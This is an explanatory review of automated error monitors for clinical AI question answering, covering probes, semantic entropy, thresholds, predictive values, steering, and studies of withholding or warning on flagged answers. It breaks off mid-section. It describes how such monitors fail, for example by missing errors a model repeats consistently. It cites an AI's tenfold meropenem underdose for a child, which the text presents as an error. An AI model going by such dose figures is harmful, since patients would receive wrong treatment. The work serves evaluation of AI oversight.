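# Acting on automated error flags in clinical AI question answering

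## What an error flag is, and who has to act on it

Clinicians now ask large language models, the text-generating AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, about drugs, diagnoses and patient records, and some of the answers are wrong. An error flag is a signal that separate software, called the monitor, raises when it scores an answer as likely to be wrong. The flag does not correct the answer or prove it wrong. After a flag, the system may withhold the answer, show it with a warning, or send it to someone to check, and each of these leaves a person with work to do.

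The maker of OpenEvidence, a medical search and decision-support tool, claims that almost two-thirds of US physicians actively use it. The UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a study by Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues that found the tool had given a dangerously high drug dose.

### From question to record

Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026), in *User Beware*, gave three cases to the free versions of six AI systems between July and September 2025. One case was an invented two-year-old girl who weighs 10 kg, has kidney and liver failure and is on continuous dialysis. Her doctors suspect an infection and want to give meropenem, an antibiotic. In one run Claude, Anthropic's model, recommended 320 to 400 mg a day. The investigators' own literature review pointed to 80 to 120 mg per kilogram a day, which for this child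 is 800 to 1,200 mg. Too low a dose can fail to control the infection. The answer still looked careful. It included correct calculations of clearance and half-life, but the dose did not visibly follow from them, and the hourly rate was off by a factor of ten.

This was a small case series on models that their makers have since replaced, so it gives no error rate for today's systems. It does show why a general caution cannot serve as an error flag. ChatGPT never acknowledged uncertainty in the responses that the investigators reviewed. Claude acknowledged it in all 18 of its responses, whether the dose was good or bad, so a reader could not have used the caution to tell which doses to doubt.

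The study involved no monitor, but suppose the hospital had one that took in the question and the answer and returned a risk score from 0 to 1, where higher means riskier. A score of 0.83 would not necessarily mean that 83 in 100 such answers are wrong. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) tested one kind of monitor on medical questions and found that its raw scores were severely miscalibrated.

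The monitor then compares the score with a threshold that someone chose in advance. If the threshold is 0.70, a score of 0.83 raises a flag and a score of 0.65 does not. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, give the general form of this rule for medical prediction models. A function g(x) measures how far to trust the model on case x. The system returns the model's prediction f(x) if g(x) reaches a threshold h, and abstains otherwise. A monitor that scores risk instead of trust reverses the comparison and flags high scores. Abstaining is meant to get a human to look, and Kompa and colleagues add that the system could still display its output when it abstains.

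Who has to act on a flag depends on what the hospital has set the system to do with the flagged answer. If the system withholds the meropenem dose, the doctor who asked must look it up in a dosing reference or phone a pharmacist. If the system shows the dose with a warning, the same doctor must decide whether to believe it. If the system refers the answer to a pharmacist or another reviewer, that person must check it and reply before the child's dose is due.

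The rule can be more complex than comparing one score with one cut-off. Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy AI for Medicine*, built a system called CHECK that judges each answer twice: a language model compares it with a curated clinical database, and a separate classifier looks for statistical signs of error in the word-by-word probabilities that several models assign. CHECK labels an answer accurate if it passes both checks. If it fails both, CHECK marks it as an error, and the developer can have the model rewrite it from verified facts. When the two checks disagree, CHECK alerts the user and sends the answer to a person to evaluate. When the database neither supports nor contradicts the answer, the classifier decides and a person confirms the label.

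The last step is to record what happened. A usable entry includes the question, the answer, the score, the threshold in force, what the clinician saw and did, any later finding on whether the answer was wrong, and the versions of the model and the monitor. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that fine-tuning a model (training it further) frequently made monitors built on the earlier version unreliable, so a hospital that logs scores without versions may average scores that aren't comparable. The log also needs the answers that weren't flagged, because without them nobody can count the errors the monitor missed.

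### Three kinds of monitor, and who can run them

One kind of monitor uses the model's internal activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes text. It is usually a probe, a small classifier trained to distinguish the activations that go with correct answers from those that go with wrong ones. Another kind asks the model the same question several times and measures how much the answers disagree. The third kind checks the answer against sources such as a drug reference, or has a second model evaluate it.

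These checks detect different signs of error. Repeated questioning would have caught much of the inconsistency in the dosing study. When one investigator gave each system the same case three times, the recommended daily dose varied by 50% on average for OpenEvidence and by 469% for ChatGPT. But repeated questioning misses an error when the model returns the same wrong dose every time. A source check can catch that error if the source covers the question, but it may not cover a toddler on high-flow dialysis.

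The detection methods a hospital can use depend on its access to the model. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods by whether they need only the text, the probabilities that the model gives to each word fragment, or the internal activations. A hospital that buys a closed commercial model over the internet receives text and may also receive probabilities, which commercial services commonly expose according to *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026). It does not normally receive activations, which probes require. Both *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) and *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) state this limit for their own methods. The hospital can still repeat questions and check sources on its own.

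The vendor faces no such barrier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes for Google's closed commercial model, though the safety monitors it reviews check for problems such as misuse and deception, not wrong doses. Vendors of clinical tools also run checks of the other kinds. In *How Doximity Ask Answers Clinical Questions* (Mullie, 2026), Doximity's head of clinical AI describes a product that takes doses from validated lookup tools instead of the model's memory, runs automated verifiers in live use and has physicians review answers. This is the company's own account. Hughes (2026) reported in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* that Doximity's newer dose-verification tool outperformed general-purpose models, but that research was also the company's own.

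A hospital that hosts an open model on its own machines can use all three kinds. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) ran models of up to 70 billion parameters offline to answer questions about the records of 183 breast-cancer patients. The most accurate model needed up to 148 GB of graphics memory, but a smaller one came within 0.2 percentage points of its accuracy with 62 GB.

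Speed also matters because a clinician is waiting. A probe adds only one pass through a small classifier. According to *Detection Without Correction* (2026), sampling repeated answers takes too long for uses that must block an error before any text appears.

If the vendor runs the monitor, the hospital may see only its effects, such as a warning or a missing answer. The hospital then depends on the vendor for the scores and the log, and would do well to secure both in the contract. No institutional monitor covers a clinician who types a question into a consumer chatbot on a personal phone, which *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians’ interactions with AI* (Hunton, The and Ilgen, 2026) describes as a regular habit.

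### The basic measures, on one example

Suppose a service gives 10,000 answers a month and 500 are wrong. This 5% error rate is realistic for at least one setting, since the best model in the Finnish study got 4.7% of 1,664 questions wrong. The monitor flags 250 of the wrong answers and 475 of the 9,500 correct ones, figures chosen for illustration.

| | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
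| Flagged | 250 | 475 | 725 |
| Not flagged | 250 | 9,025 | 9,275 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that the monitor flags, here 250 out of 500, or 50%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that it flags, here 475 out of 9,500, or 5%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, here 250 out of 725, or about 34%. So roughly two in three of the 24 or so flags that a clinician or pharmacist receives each day will be on correct answers. The monitor does not flag the other 250 wrong answers each month, so 2.7% of unflagged answers are wrong.

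Even with a false-alarm rate of only 5%, false alarms outnumber true ones here, because correct answers outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. This imbalance grows as the AI improves. If only 100 answers in 10,000 were wrong and the monitor kept the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate, it would flag 50 wrong answers and 495 correct ones, so about one flag in eleven would be right. When a hospital upgrades its model, each flag can therefore become less likely to be right, even though the monitor hasn't changed.

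Researchers usually report a different figure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that an answer picked at random from the 500 wrong ones gets a higher risk score than one picked at random from the 9,500 correct ones. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. Li and colleagues use it as their main measure because it compares monitors across all thresholds. Because it isn't tied to one threshold, a hospital can't use it to work out how many flags to expect. The AUROC also can't be calculated from the counts in the table. Every flagged answer scores higher than every unflagged one, but the counts don't show the order within each group, so any AUROC from 0.475 to 0.975 would fit them.

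All of these figures depend on what counts as wrong. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, distinguish an answer that contradicts established facts from one that its designated source does not support; an answer can have either fault without the other. The figures also depend on how severe an error must be to count. In the Finnish study, 2.9% of answers contained a clinically significant error, so around two in five of the wrong answers did not. In NOHARM, a study that ran 1,100 real clinical cases through a range of AI systems, 76.6% of the harmful errors were omissions (Fortune, 2026). A monitor that checks each stated claim against a source can miss omissions, because every sentence in the answer may be supported.

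### Flags on the AI's answer, alerts on the clinician's decision

An override is a clinician's decision to proceed against a flag or alert after seeing it. An override is not necessarily a mistake. In the running example, a clinician who used the answer despite the flag would be right 475 times out of 725. Alert fatigue is the decline in response as people meet many alerts, especially unhelpful ones. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output even when it is wrong. A missing flag can lead to automation bias if clinicians come to read it as approval.

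Much of the evidence on these responses comes from a different kind of warning, about the clinician's own decision, such as a software alert about the dose or an interaction when a doctor orders a drug. Rule-based alert systems and pharmacist verification both guard against prescription errors, which cause at least 1.5 million preventable adverse events a year in the United States, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Language models have begun to do similar work. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studies one as a support for medication safety in 16 specialties, and *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) compares 15 models at finding errors in clinical notes.

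A doctor who receives an alert on a prescription has already made a decision, usually for a reason, and overriding the alert means standing by it. But a doctor asks an AI a question because they don't have the answer to hand, so overriding a flag on its answer means trusting one machine output over another, perhaps without the knowledge to judge between them. Hunton and colleagues expect clinicians to consult AI on complex or ill-defined problems, where they should be most sceptical of their own ability to catch an error. A flag is also harder to act on than a drug-interaction alert, which identifies the problem so that the doctor can change the order. A probe's flag is only a number above a cut-off, and a doctor who heeds it still doesn't know what dose to give the child.

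Findings about attention, such as clinicians responding less as warnings multiply, plausibly carry over from alerts to flags, because both take up the same clinician's time. Override rates are a weaker guide to how doctors will treat flags, because a doctor who rejects an alert is defending their own judgement, and there is no strong reason to expect the same doctor to defend a chatbot's answer as often.

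## Measure what the monitor catches and misses

The worked example assumed that the monitor catches half of the wrong answers and flags 5% of the correct ones. A hospital can learn the real figures only by running its monitor on answers that someone has already judged right or wrong. Researchers have done this on medical questions, mostly with the correctness probe, which reads the model's activations, and semantic entropy, which measures how much the model's repeated answers to the same question differ in meaning.

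### How to build a correctness probe

The developer gives the model several thousand questions with known answers, stores its replies and labels each one right or wrong. For multiple-choice questions, a program can compare the model's chosen letter with the correct one. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) used another language model to judge free-text answers.

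For each question, the developer also records the model's activations at one layer and one point in the text. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) recorded them just before the model began to answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open general-purpose model from Meta, this gives 14,336 numbers per question.

The developer then fits a classifier to these numbers, usually a logistic regression:

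risk score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Fitting adjusts w and b until wrong answers tend to score higher than correct ones. The developer repeats this at every layer and keeps the layer where the probe works best.

Finally, the developer tests the probe on questions it has not seen. Vankadaru and colleagues split their answers into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. This shows whether the probe has only memorised its training questions, but not how well it will do on a different kind of question.

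A probe that reads the activations before the answer begins can block a bad answer before any text appears, but in effect it scores the question rather than the particular answer. If the model gives the right meropenem dose on one run and the wrong dose on the next, it gives both the same score. A probe that reads the activations at the end of the answer can distinguish the two, but only once the model has finished writing.

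### How semantic entropy works

Semantic entropy needs no training labels, but measuring how well it works requires labelled answers. Phillips and colleagues generated ten answers to each question with the model's randomness turned up. A smaller language model then compared the answers in pairs and grouped two together if each implied the other, as "800 mg a day" and "0.8 g daily" would.

The score is the entropy of the group sizes:

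H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If all ten answers mean the same thing, H is 0. If seven agree, two give a second dose and one gives a third, H is 0.80. If all ten differ, H is 2.30.

The full method requires ten extra answers per question, plus the comparisons. Phillips and colleagues also tried a version that needs less computation, a probe that predicts the entropy from a single pass. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions based on research abstracts, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.72 across four models, against 0.76 for the full method.

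### How well probes do on medical questions

Vankadaru and colleagues tested their probe on about 21,000 answers from each of four open models. The questions came from two collections of medical exam questions and two about biomedical research papers. The AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.86, but the collections differ greatly in difficulty. Llama-3.1-8B got 29% of the US licensing-exam questions wrong and under 2% of those in the largest research collection. A probe can therefore have a good AUROC because it distinguishes between the collections, even if it detects no sign of error in individual answers.

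The published counts show how much this could matter. In the table, every figure after the error rate is an AUROC. "Collection only" is the AUROC a score would reach using only the error rate of the question's collection.

| Model | Answers wrong | Probe, all questions | Collection only | Probe, licensing-exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 45% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Meditron-7B | 56% | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
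| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 57% | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.79 |

For the three medical models, the probe does little better than guessing once all the questions come from the licensing exam. Only the Llama probe still does clearly better. A hospital could have the same problem with specialties. If the model is weak in oncology, a monitor might give every oncology question a high score. That is useful to know, but it doesn't help an oncologist decide which answer to doubt.

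The probes also transferred poorly. A Meditron probe trained on one exam collection scored 0.51 to 0.53 on the other. The Llama probe scored 0.76 to 0.82 when trained on one exam and tested on the other, but only about 0.55 on either exam when trained on the expert-labelled research questions.

These AUROCs translate into flags as follows. At the threshold where the Llama probe catches half of the wrong answers, 58% of its flags are right. With 21% of answers wrong, that implies a false-alarm rate of about 9%. The positive predictive value at any other error rate e then follows from

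PPV = (sensitivity × e) / (sensitivity × e + false-alarm rate × (1 − e)).

At the 5% error rate of the earlier example, 22% of the same probe's flags would be right. Lowering the threshold to catch 90% of wrong answers would also flag a third of the correct ones, and only 12% of flags would be right. Vankadaru and colleagues report much better precision for Meditron, with 74% of flags right at 90% sensitivity. But 56% of Meditron's answers were wrong, so flagging every answer would already have given 56% precision.

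Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, also worked with Llama-3.1-8B and the US licensing exam, but had the model reason step by step and read the activations at the end of the answer. The AUROC was 0.716 on a held-out 30% of the answers collected for training, but fell to 0.610 on the exam's separate test set of 1,273 questions. Liu attributes most of the drop to temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. It was 0.8 for the training answers and 0.1 for the test. When Liu withheld the riskiest 40% of test answers, accuracy on the rest rose from about 67% to 72%, so more than a quarter of the remaining answers were still wrong.

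Between them, Liu and Vankadaru and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.79, 0.72 and 0.61 for probes on the same model and exam. A hospital has no good reason to assume that its own AUROC will match any of these. The same applies to a vendor's figure, unless the vendor measured it with the settings the hospital will use.

### Confidently wrong answers

Semantic entropy, like any monitor based on repeated questioning, misses errors that the model makes every time. Ten identical wrong doses score zero, just as ten identical right ones do. Phillips and colleagues call such answers confidently wrong. They were a particular problem with Qwen3-4B on general-knowledge questions, where many right and wrong answers had an entropy of zero. The probe still gave those answers different scores, and it beat semantic entropy overall, with an AUROC of 0.89 against 0.84. With Llama-3.2-3B, semantic entropy did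 better, at 0.88 against the probe's 0.81, so the better monitor depends on the model.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this blind spot in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They sampled 15 answers per question and separated the errors that every sample repeated from those that varied. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones, which is no better than guessing and sometimes worse. Probes trained on the same kind of question reached 0.75 to 0.86 on the repeated errors.

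Tan and colleagues also compared models ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters. Varying errors were much rarer in the larger models, while repeated errors were about as common. If that holds for clinical questions, repeated questioning will catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. However, the study used science and trivia questions, so its exact figures can't be assumed to apply to drug doses.

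A second model can help, because different models rarely make the same mistake. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B always gave the same wrong answer. Tan and colleagues had a second model read the first model's answer and trained a probe on the second model's activations. Combining the two probes raised the AUROC on repeated errors to between 0.81 and 0.93.

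This partly solves the access problem, because a hospital that buys a closed model could run its answers through an open model on the hospital's own machines and probe that one. In one of Tan and colleagues' comparisons, a probe on Llama-3.1-70B performed better on answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B than a probe on Qwen's own activations (0.87 against 0.83). But a hospital would usually be using a weaker open model to check a stronger closed one, and the method may work less well in that case.

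### Why a good AUROC can miss an error target

A hospital may want a guarantee that no more than, say, 10% of the answers it shows are wrong. Phillips and colleagues tested whether monitors can provide such a guarantee. They chose the most permissive threshold that met the target on one set of questions, then used a new set to measure the error rate among answers that passed the threshold. They did this for targets from 5% to 30% and averaged the gap between the target and the measured error rate.

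On general-knowledge questions with Gemma-3-4B, semantic entropy and the probe both had an AUROC of 0.752, but the average gap was 21.5 percentage points for semantic entropy and 7.4 for the probe. AUROC covers the whole ranking of answers, while meeting a strict target depends on the answers that look safest. If confidently wrong answers are among them, tightening the threshold removes other answers before it removes those errors.

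On the biomedical questions in BioASQ, the gap averaged 11 points for semantic entropy and 22 for the probe. Phillips and colleagues recommend combining the two scores, which helped in most of their comparisons. But on BioASQ, adding the probe to semantic entropy narrowed the gap for two models and widened it for the other two, in Qwen's case from 20 points to 39. Some of this is probably noise, since each model had only about 150 questions for setting the threshold and 150 for checking it.

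A monitor can't make a service safe when most of the answers are wrong. On the hardest set, open-ended versions of medical exam questions, the models were right only 17% to 23% of the time. For Gemma, six of the seven scores got the result that Phillips and colleagues assign when no threshold lets any answer through.

### Larger models, long answers and single claims

Apart from Tan and colleagues' comparison, these results come from models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on short or exam-style questions. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested semantic entropy on ten open models of up to 70 billion parameters, using 1,810 exam questions from 11 clinical specialties. On the six most common specialties, it reached an AUROC of 0.84 with DeepSeek-R1-70B and 0.86 with the 32-billion-parameter s1.1. Larger models gave more accurate answers, but their errors were not always easier to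 detect. The smallest model (3 billion parameters) had the highest AUROC overall, although it answered only about half of the obstetrics and gynaecology questions correctly.

Testoni and Calixto also tried a monitor that needs much less computation, for models that write out their reasoning. It measures the length of the reasoning and counts the self-directed questions and the uses of "Wait" in it. A simple regression on these three features reached 0.79 and 0.77 on the same two models, using only one answer per question.

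Exam questions have one answer, whereas a clinician's question often gets several paragraphs that mix correct and incorrect statements. A flag on the whole text doesn't show the reader which statements to check. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes that score each word fragment as the model produces it, so a flag can mark a single name, date or citation. To get training labels, they had a language model with web search check each of these items in thousands of long answers.

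They then tested the probes on HealthBench, a set of health questions not used in training. On Llama-3.3-70B, a simple linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also adjusts the model slightly had 0.91. Semantic entropy, adapted for long text, had only 0.60. On long answers, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones, so exam results may be a poor guide to how well a probe will work in a service that writes paragraphs.

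The better probe caught 71% of the fabricated items at a false-alarm rate of 10%. The false-alarm rate applies to each item, and a long answer contains many. If an answer has 20 correct names, dates and citations and false alarms occur independently, the chance of at least one false flag is 88%.

The labels were also imperfect. When Obeso and colleagues planted known errors in text, their labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged items. The probes also target made-up things, not false connections between real ones. In the case of the two-year-old, meropenem is a real drug and 400 mg is a real quantity, and the error is in pairing that quantity with that child. Obeso and colleagues name this kind of error as a core limitation of their method.

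### Why the system cannot simply repair what it flags

Steering is an attempt to improve a model's answers by changing the activation pattern that a probe has linked to errors. While the model writes, software adds a fixed set of numbers to its activations to push them away from the pattern typical of wrong answers and towards the one typical of right answers.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried this on 400 short patient cases. A physician wrote half of them, and the rest were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Three physicians judged that 144 cases contained a hazard, such as an emergency or a dangerous drug interaction. The model Qwen 2.5 7B caught 65 of these, or 45%. A probe on its activations separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

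This probe detects whether the patient's case is hazardous, but not directly whether the model's answer is wrong. To use it as an error monitor, a developer would have to flag cases where the probe detects a hazard but the answer recommends no action. Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe as a safety monitor but did not test one. Their closest measurement was how well the model's activations separate the hazards it caught from those it missed. The AUROC was 0.814, measured on the same 144 cases they had used to derive the measure.

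The contrast between 0.982 and 45% is also weaker than it looks. The physician-written half contained 132 of the 144 hazards, so a probe that only told the two sources apart would reach about 0.83. The 45% comes from a keyword search that looked for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better search put the figure at 73%, but even so, the model failed to recommend urgent action for 39 of the 144.

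Steering corrected few of the misses. By the original count, Qwen had missed 79 hazards and caught 65. The best method corrected 19 of the misses, or 24%, but made Qwen miss 4 of the hazards it had caught. At a more usual strength, the same method corrected five misses and caused five new ones. Another method adjusted internal features statistically linked to hazards and changed no outcomes. A third, tested on a different model, corrected 17 misses but lost 25 correct detections, about the same as random changes did. These counts cover only hazardous cases, so they don't show whether the strongest steering also made the model flag benign ones.

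Liu tested 29 steering configurations on the 1,273 exam questions and found no reliable gain from any of them. In the conditions that Liu examined closely, steering changed 38% to 56% of the answers, but it made at least as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. One version cut accuracy by 12 percentage points. Vankadaru and colleagues found no significant benefit in any of 16 combinations of model and question set, although some of these included fewer than 50 wrong answers, so the tests could easily have missed a small effect.

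According to Liu, a probe can detect errors from any pattern that accompanies them, but a repair has to change their cause. Liu found that the pattern marking the errors overlapped heavily with activity the model needs to answer correctly, so changing one disturbed the other. Repair may still be possible, since a small neural network that learned to adjust the activations case by case raised accuracy by 2.8 points, fixing 140 answers and breaking 104. But that is too many new errors for a clinical tool, and a doctor couldn't tell the fixed answers from the broken ones. For now, a flagged answer needs new information from a person, a reference source or another attempt at the question.

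### Test the monitor on local questions

A local test starts with questions that the hospital's own clinicians have asked, from every department that will use the service. The test should use the model version, instructions, temperature and reference documents planned for live use, since Liu's result suggests that a single setting can greatly reduce a probe's performance. The testers should set aside a final batch of questions that nobody has used to train the probe, pick a layer or choose an operating point. They should keep different wordings of the same question in one batch, because otherwise the test may include rewordings of questions used in training.

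Clinicians then label the answers without seeing the monitor's scores. Two should judge each answer independently, with a third to settle disagreements, because trained reviewers differ. When two clinical students in Liu's study sorted answers by type of error, their agreement beyond chance was 0.61, where 1 is perfect. The label should record whether the answer is wrong, how much harm it could do, whether the error is a false statement or an omission and, in a long answer, which sentence is at fault.

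The test needs many questions to measure sensitivity precisely. At a 5% error rate, even 1,000 answers contain only about 50 wrong ones. If the monitor catches 25 of those, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 37% to 63%. Testers can add difficult questions to collect errors faster, but they must then use the formula above to recalculate the positive predictive value for the error rate of ordinary use. They must also keep checking accuracy after launch because the mix of questions will change.

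Evaluations should report results by specialty. Testoni and Calixto found that both accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty scores varied with the specialty and the type of question. One biomedical model was the most accurate of all ten on procedures and operations, but its uncertainty scores were at their least reliable there. It also helps to calculate how well a score based on specialty alone would perform, as in the table above. If the monitor barely beats that score, its flags mostly reflect which subjects the model tends to get wrong.

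The testers should also ask the model each question ten times and report the monitor's sensitivity separately for errors the model repeats every time. A clinician who double-checks by asking again will miss these errors too.

A monitor's sensitivity to serious errors should be reported separately, because the overall figure can hide poor performance on them. None of the studies above compares how well a monitor detects serious and trivial errors. If 20 of 50 wrong answers could cause serious harm, and the monitor catches 25 of the 50 but only 5 of those 20, its sensitivity is 50% overall but 25% for serious errors. Basu and colleagues' breakdown of one model's hazard detection shows how uneven such results can be. The model caught seven of nine paediatric emergencies but none of the four paediatric overdoses.

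## Choose between withholding, warning and referring

Once a hospital knows which errors its monitor catches, it has to decide what the system does with a flagged answer. The table applies the six main options to the two-year-old on dialysis whose doctor asked for a meropenem dose.

| Action | What the doctor gets | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the whole answer | A notice that the system has no reliable answer | Another source that the doctor can reach in time |
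| Withhold the doubtful part | General advice on the drug, with the dose left out | A monitor that can locate the error, and a gap that the doctor will notice |
| Show the answer with a warning | "320 to 400 mg a day", marked as doubtful | A reader with the knowledge and time to check it |
| Ask for missing information | A question, such as how fast the dialysis is running | An error that comes from the missing fact, and a user who knows that fact |
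| Retry with a stronger system | A second answer, after a short wait | A second system that is right where the first was wrong |
| Refer it to a person | A checked answer, later | A qualified reviewer who replies before the dose is due |

A service can combine these options, for example by withholding the dose while a pharmacist checks it. Withholding only part of an answer is the hardest to do well, because many monitors can't locate the error. Removing one sentence can also change what the rest means. If the system cuts a doubtful line about adjusting the dose for kidney failure but leaves the standard dose in place, the answer becomes more dangerous.

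### The case for withholding

Kompa and colleagues compare abstention with a doctor's habit of seeking a second opinion on an unusual case. In one example, they trained a heart-disease model on 1,000 resampled versions of the same data and measured how much each patient's risk estimate varied. Two patients had similar average risks, 55% and 65%, but the second patient's estimates varied about twice as much, with a standard deviation of 15.3 percentage points against 7.6. They would therefore seek more information before acting on that patient's estimate.

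If the service in the running example withholds every flagged answer, its coverage (the share of questions it still answers) falls to about 93%, and doctors lose 475 correct answers along with the 250 wrong ones. Whether patients benefit depends on what the doctors then do with those 725 questions.

Researchers have usually estimated this from existing records. They take cases for which they have both the AI's prediction and a decision a doctor made alone, and use the doctor's decision wherever the AI would abstain. This assumes that a doctor who knows the AI has withheld a prediction decides exactly as they would without the AI.

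### What clinicians did when the AI withheld its prediction

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read case descriptions based on 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. Three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung condition), and a patient can have any combination of them or none. The clinicians judged how likely each cause was and decided whether to give the matching treatment (antibiotics, diuretics or steroids, respectively). At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to establish the true diagnoses.

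Jabbour and colleagues tested an AI that gave each cause a score from 0 to 100. They randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to use a version that replaced some scores with "the model defers to you". Before starting, the second group had to confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the AI had predicted the condition. Each clinician did three cases without the AI and then six with it.

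The AI produced 135 scores, 28 of which were hidden. About 11% of these 28 were correct. The results below cover only the 28 hidden scores.

| | No AI | AI predictions shown | AI predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

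Withholding the predictions returned unneeded treatments to the baseline rate. It did not reduce missed treatments, which were as common as when clinicians saw the mostly wrong predictions and significantly more common than with no AI. Overall accuracy was still 7 percentage points below the baseline, though the difference was not statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues point out that in respiratory failure a missed treatment may do more harm than an unneeded one.

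They offer two explanations. Clinicians may have taken the AI's silence to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had confirmed that it did not mean this. Or the scores they could still see may have drawn their attention to the other causes. Either way, the assumption behind the simulations did not hold for the kind of error that mattered most.

The effect seemed to depend on experience. Among the 181 clinicians who said they had never used a decision-support tool in practice, missed treatments rose from 30% to 43% when the AI abstained. Among the 78 who had used one, missed treatments rose from 35% to 37%. The comparison was exploratory and had no significance test, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians. Training might reduce the problem, but the study did not test whether it does.

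The design also limits what a hospital can conclude. Participants answered written cases in an online survey that took about 20 minutes, with no patient at risk. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or haste could explain part of the change from baseline. Neither could explain the difference between the two AI groups, because participants were assigned to those groups at random.

The larger problem is that Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses, which a real monitor would not have, to decide which predictions to hide. In the running example, 66% of the withheld answers would be correct, compared with 11% in the study, and half of the wrong answers would still reach the doctor. The recovery from 50% to 55% is therefore probably better than a real monitor would achieve.

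The AI in this study also gave three scores rather than a written answer, so the result applies best to answers that list several diagnoses or treatments. If the system removes one item from such a list, a doctor may overlook it, as these clinicians did. A doctor is less likely to overlook a missing dose, because nobody can prescribe meropenem without one. The more likely results are a delay or a guess, which the study did not measure.

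A system that withholds one item should at least name it and ask the doctor to decide about it separately. Naming it alone is unlikely to be enough, since the message in the study already appeared beside the condition it referred to.

### Whether to show the doubtful answer

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2022) compared four ways of telling people that an AI had deferred to them. The researchers recruited 198 people online to judge whether photos from wildlife cameras contained an animal. The AI had deferred on all 80 photos, and the researchers chose them so that its hidden prediction was right for exactly half. Each participant judged 20 photos under each condition.

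| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The photo alone | 58.4% |
| A notice that the AI had deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56% |
| The notice and the prediction | about 59% |

(The last two figures follow from averages that Bondi and colleagues published.)

The notice helped here, but clinicians in the respiratory-failure study missed more treatments after seeing one. Bondi and colleagues suspect that participants took the notice as a sign of a difficult photo and concentrated harder. The results may differ because the wildlife AI withheld its only output, leaving no other predictions to distract participants. If so, withholding a whole answer may be safer than withholding part of one. But the people and tasks also differed, and Bondi and colleagues do not expect their results to hold for every dataset or level of expertise.

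The experiment also gives a rough comparison between withholding an answer and showing it with a warning. Participants did better with the notice alone than with the notice and the prediction. Compared with seeing the photo alone, seeing the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points where the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points where it was wrong. The loss was larger because people tended to struggle with the same photos as the AI.

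These two numbers imply a break-even point. If a share p of the flagged predictions is wrong, showing them changes accuracy by

5.1 × (1 − p) − 8.7 × p

percentage points. The result is negative when p is above about 37%. In the experiment p was 50%, so showing the predictions did harm on balance. In the running example the positive predictive value is 34%, which is close to break-even.

The 37% is not a suitable figure for drug doses because it is based on lay people looking at photos, with all mistakes weighted equally. The reasoning behind it still applies. When most flags are false alarms, withholding removes more good answers than bad ones, so a warning becomes more attractive. The case for withholding is stronger if most flags are right or a single error could kill. A warning's effect also depends on its wording and placement.

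### Errors that withholding lets through

Withholding protects patients only from the errors that get a high risk score. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) studied models that predict which of 25 conditions an intensive-care patient has. The models abstained on the predictions they were least certain about, which should have improved performance on the rest.

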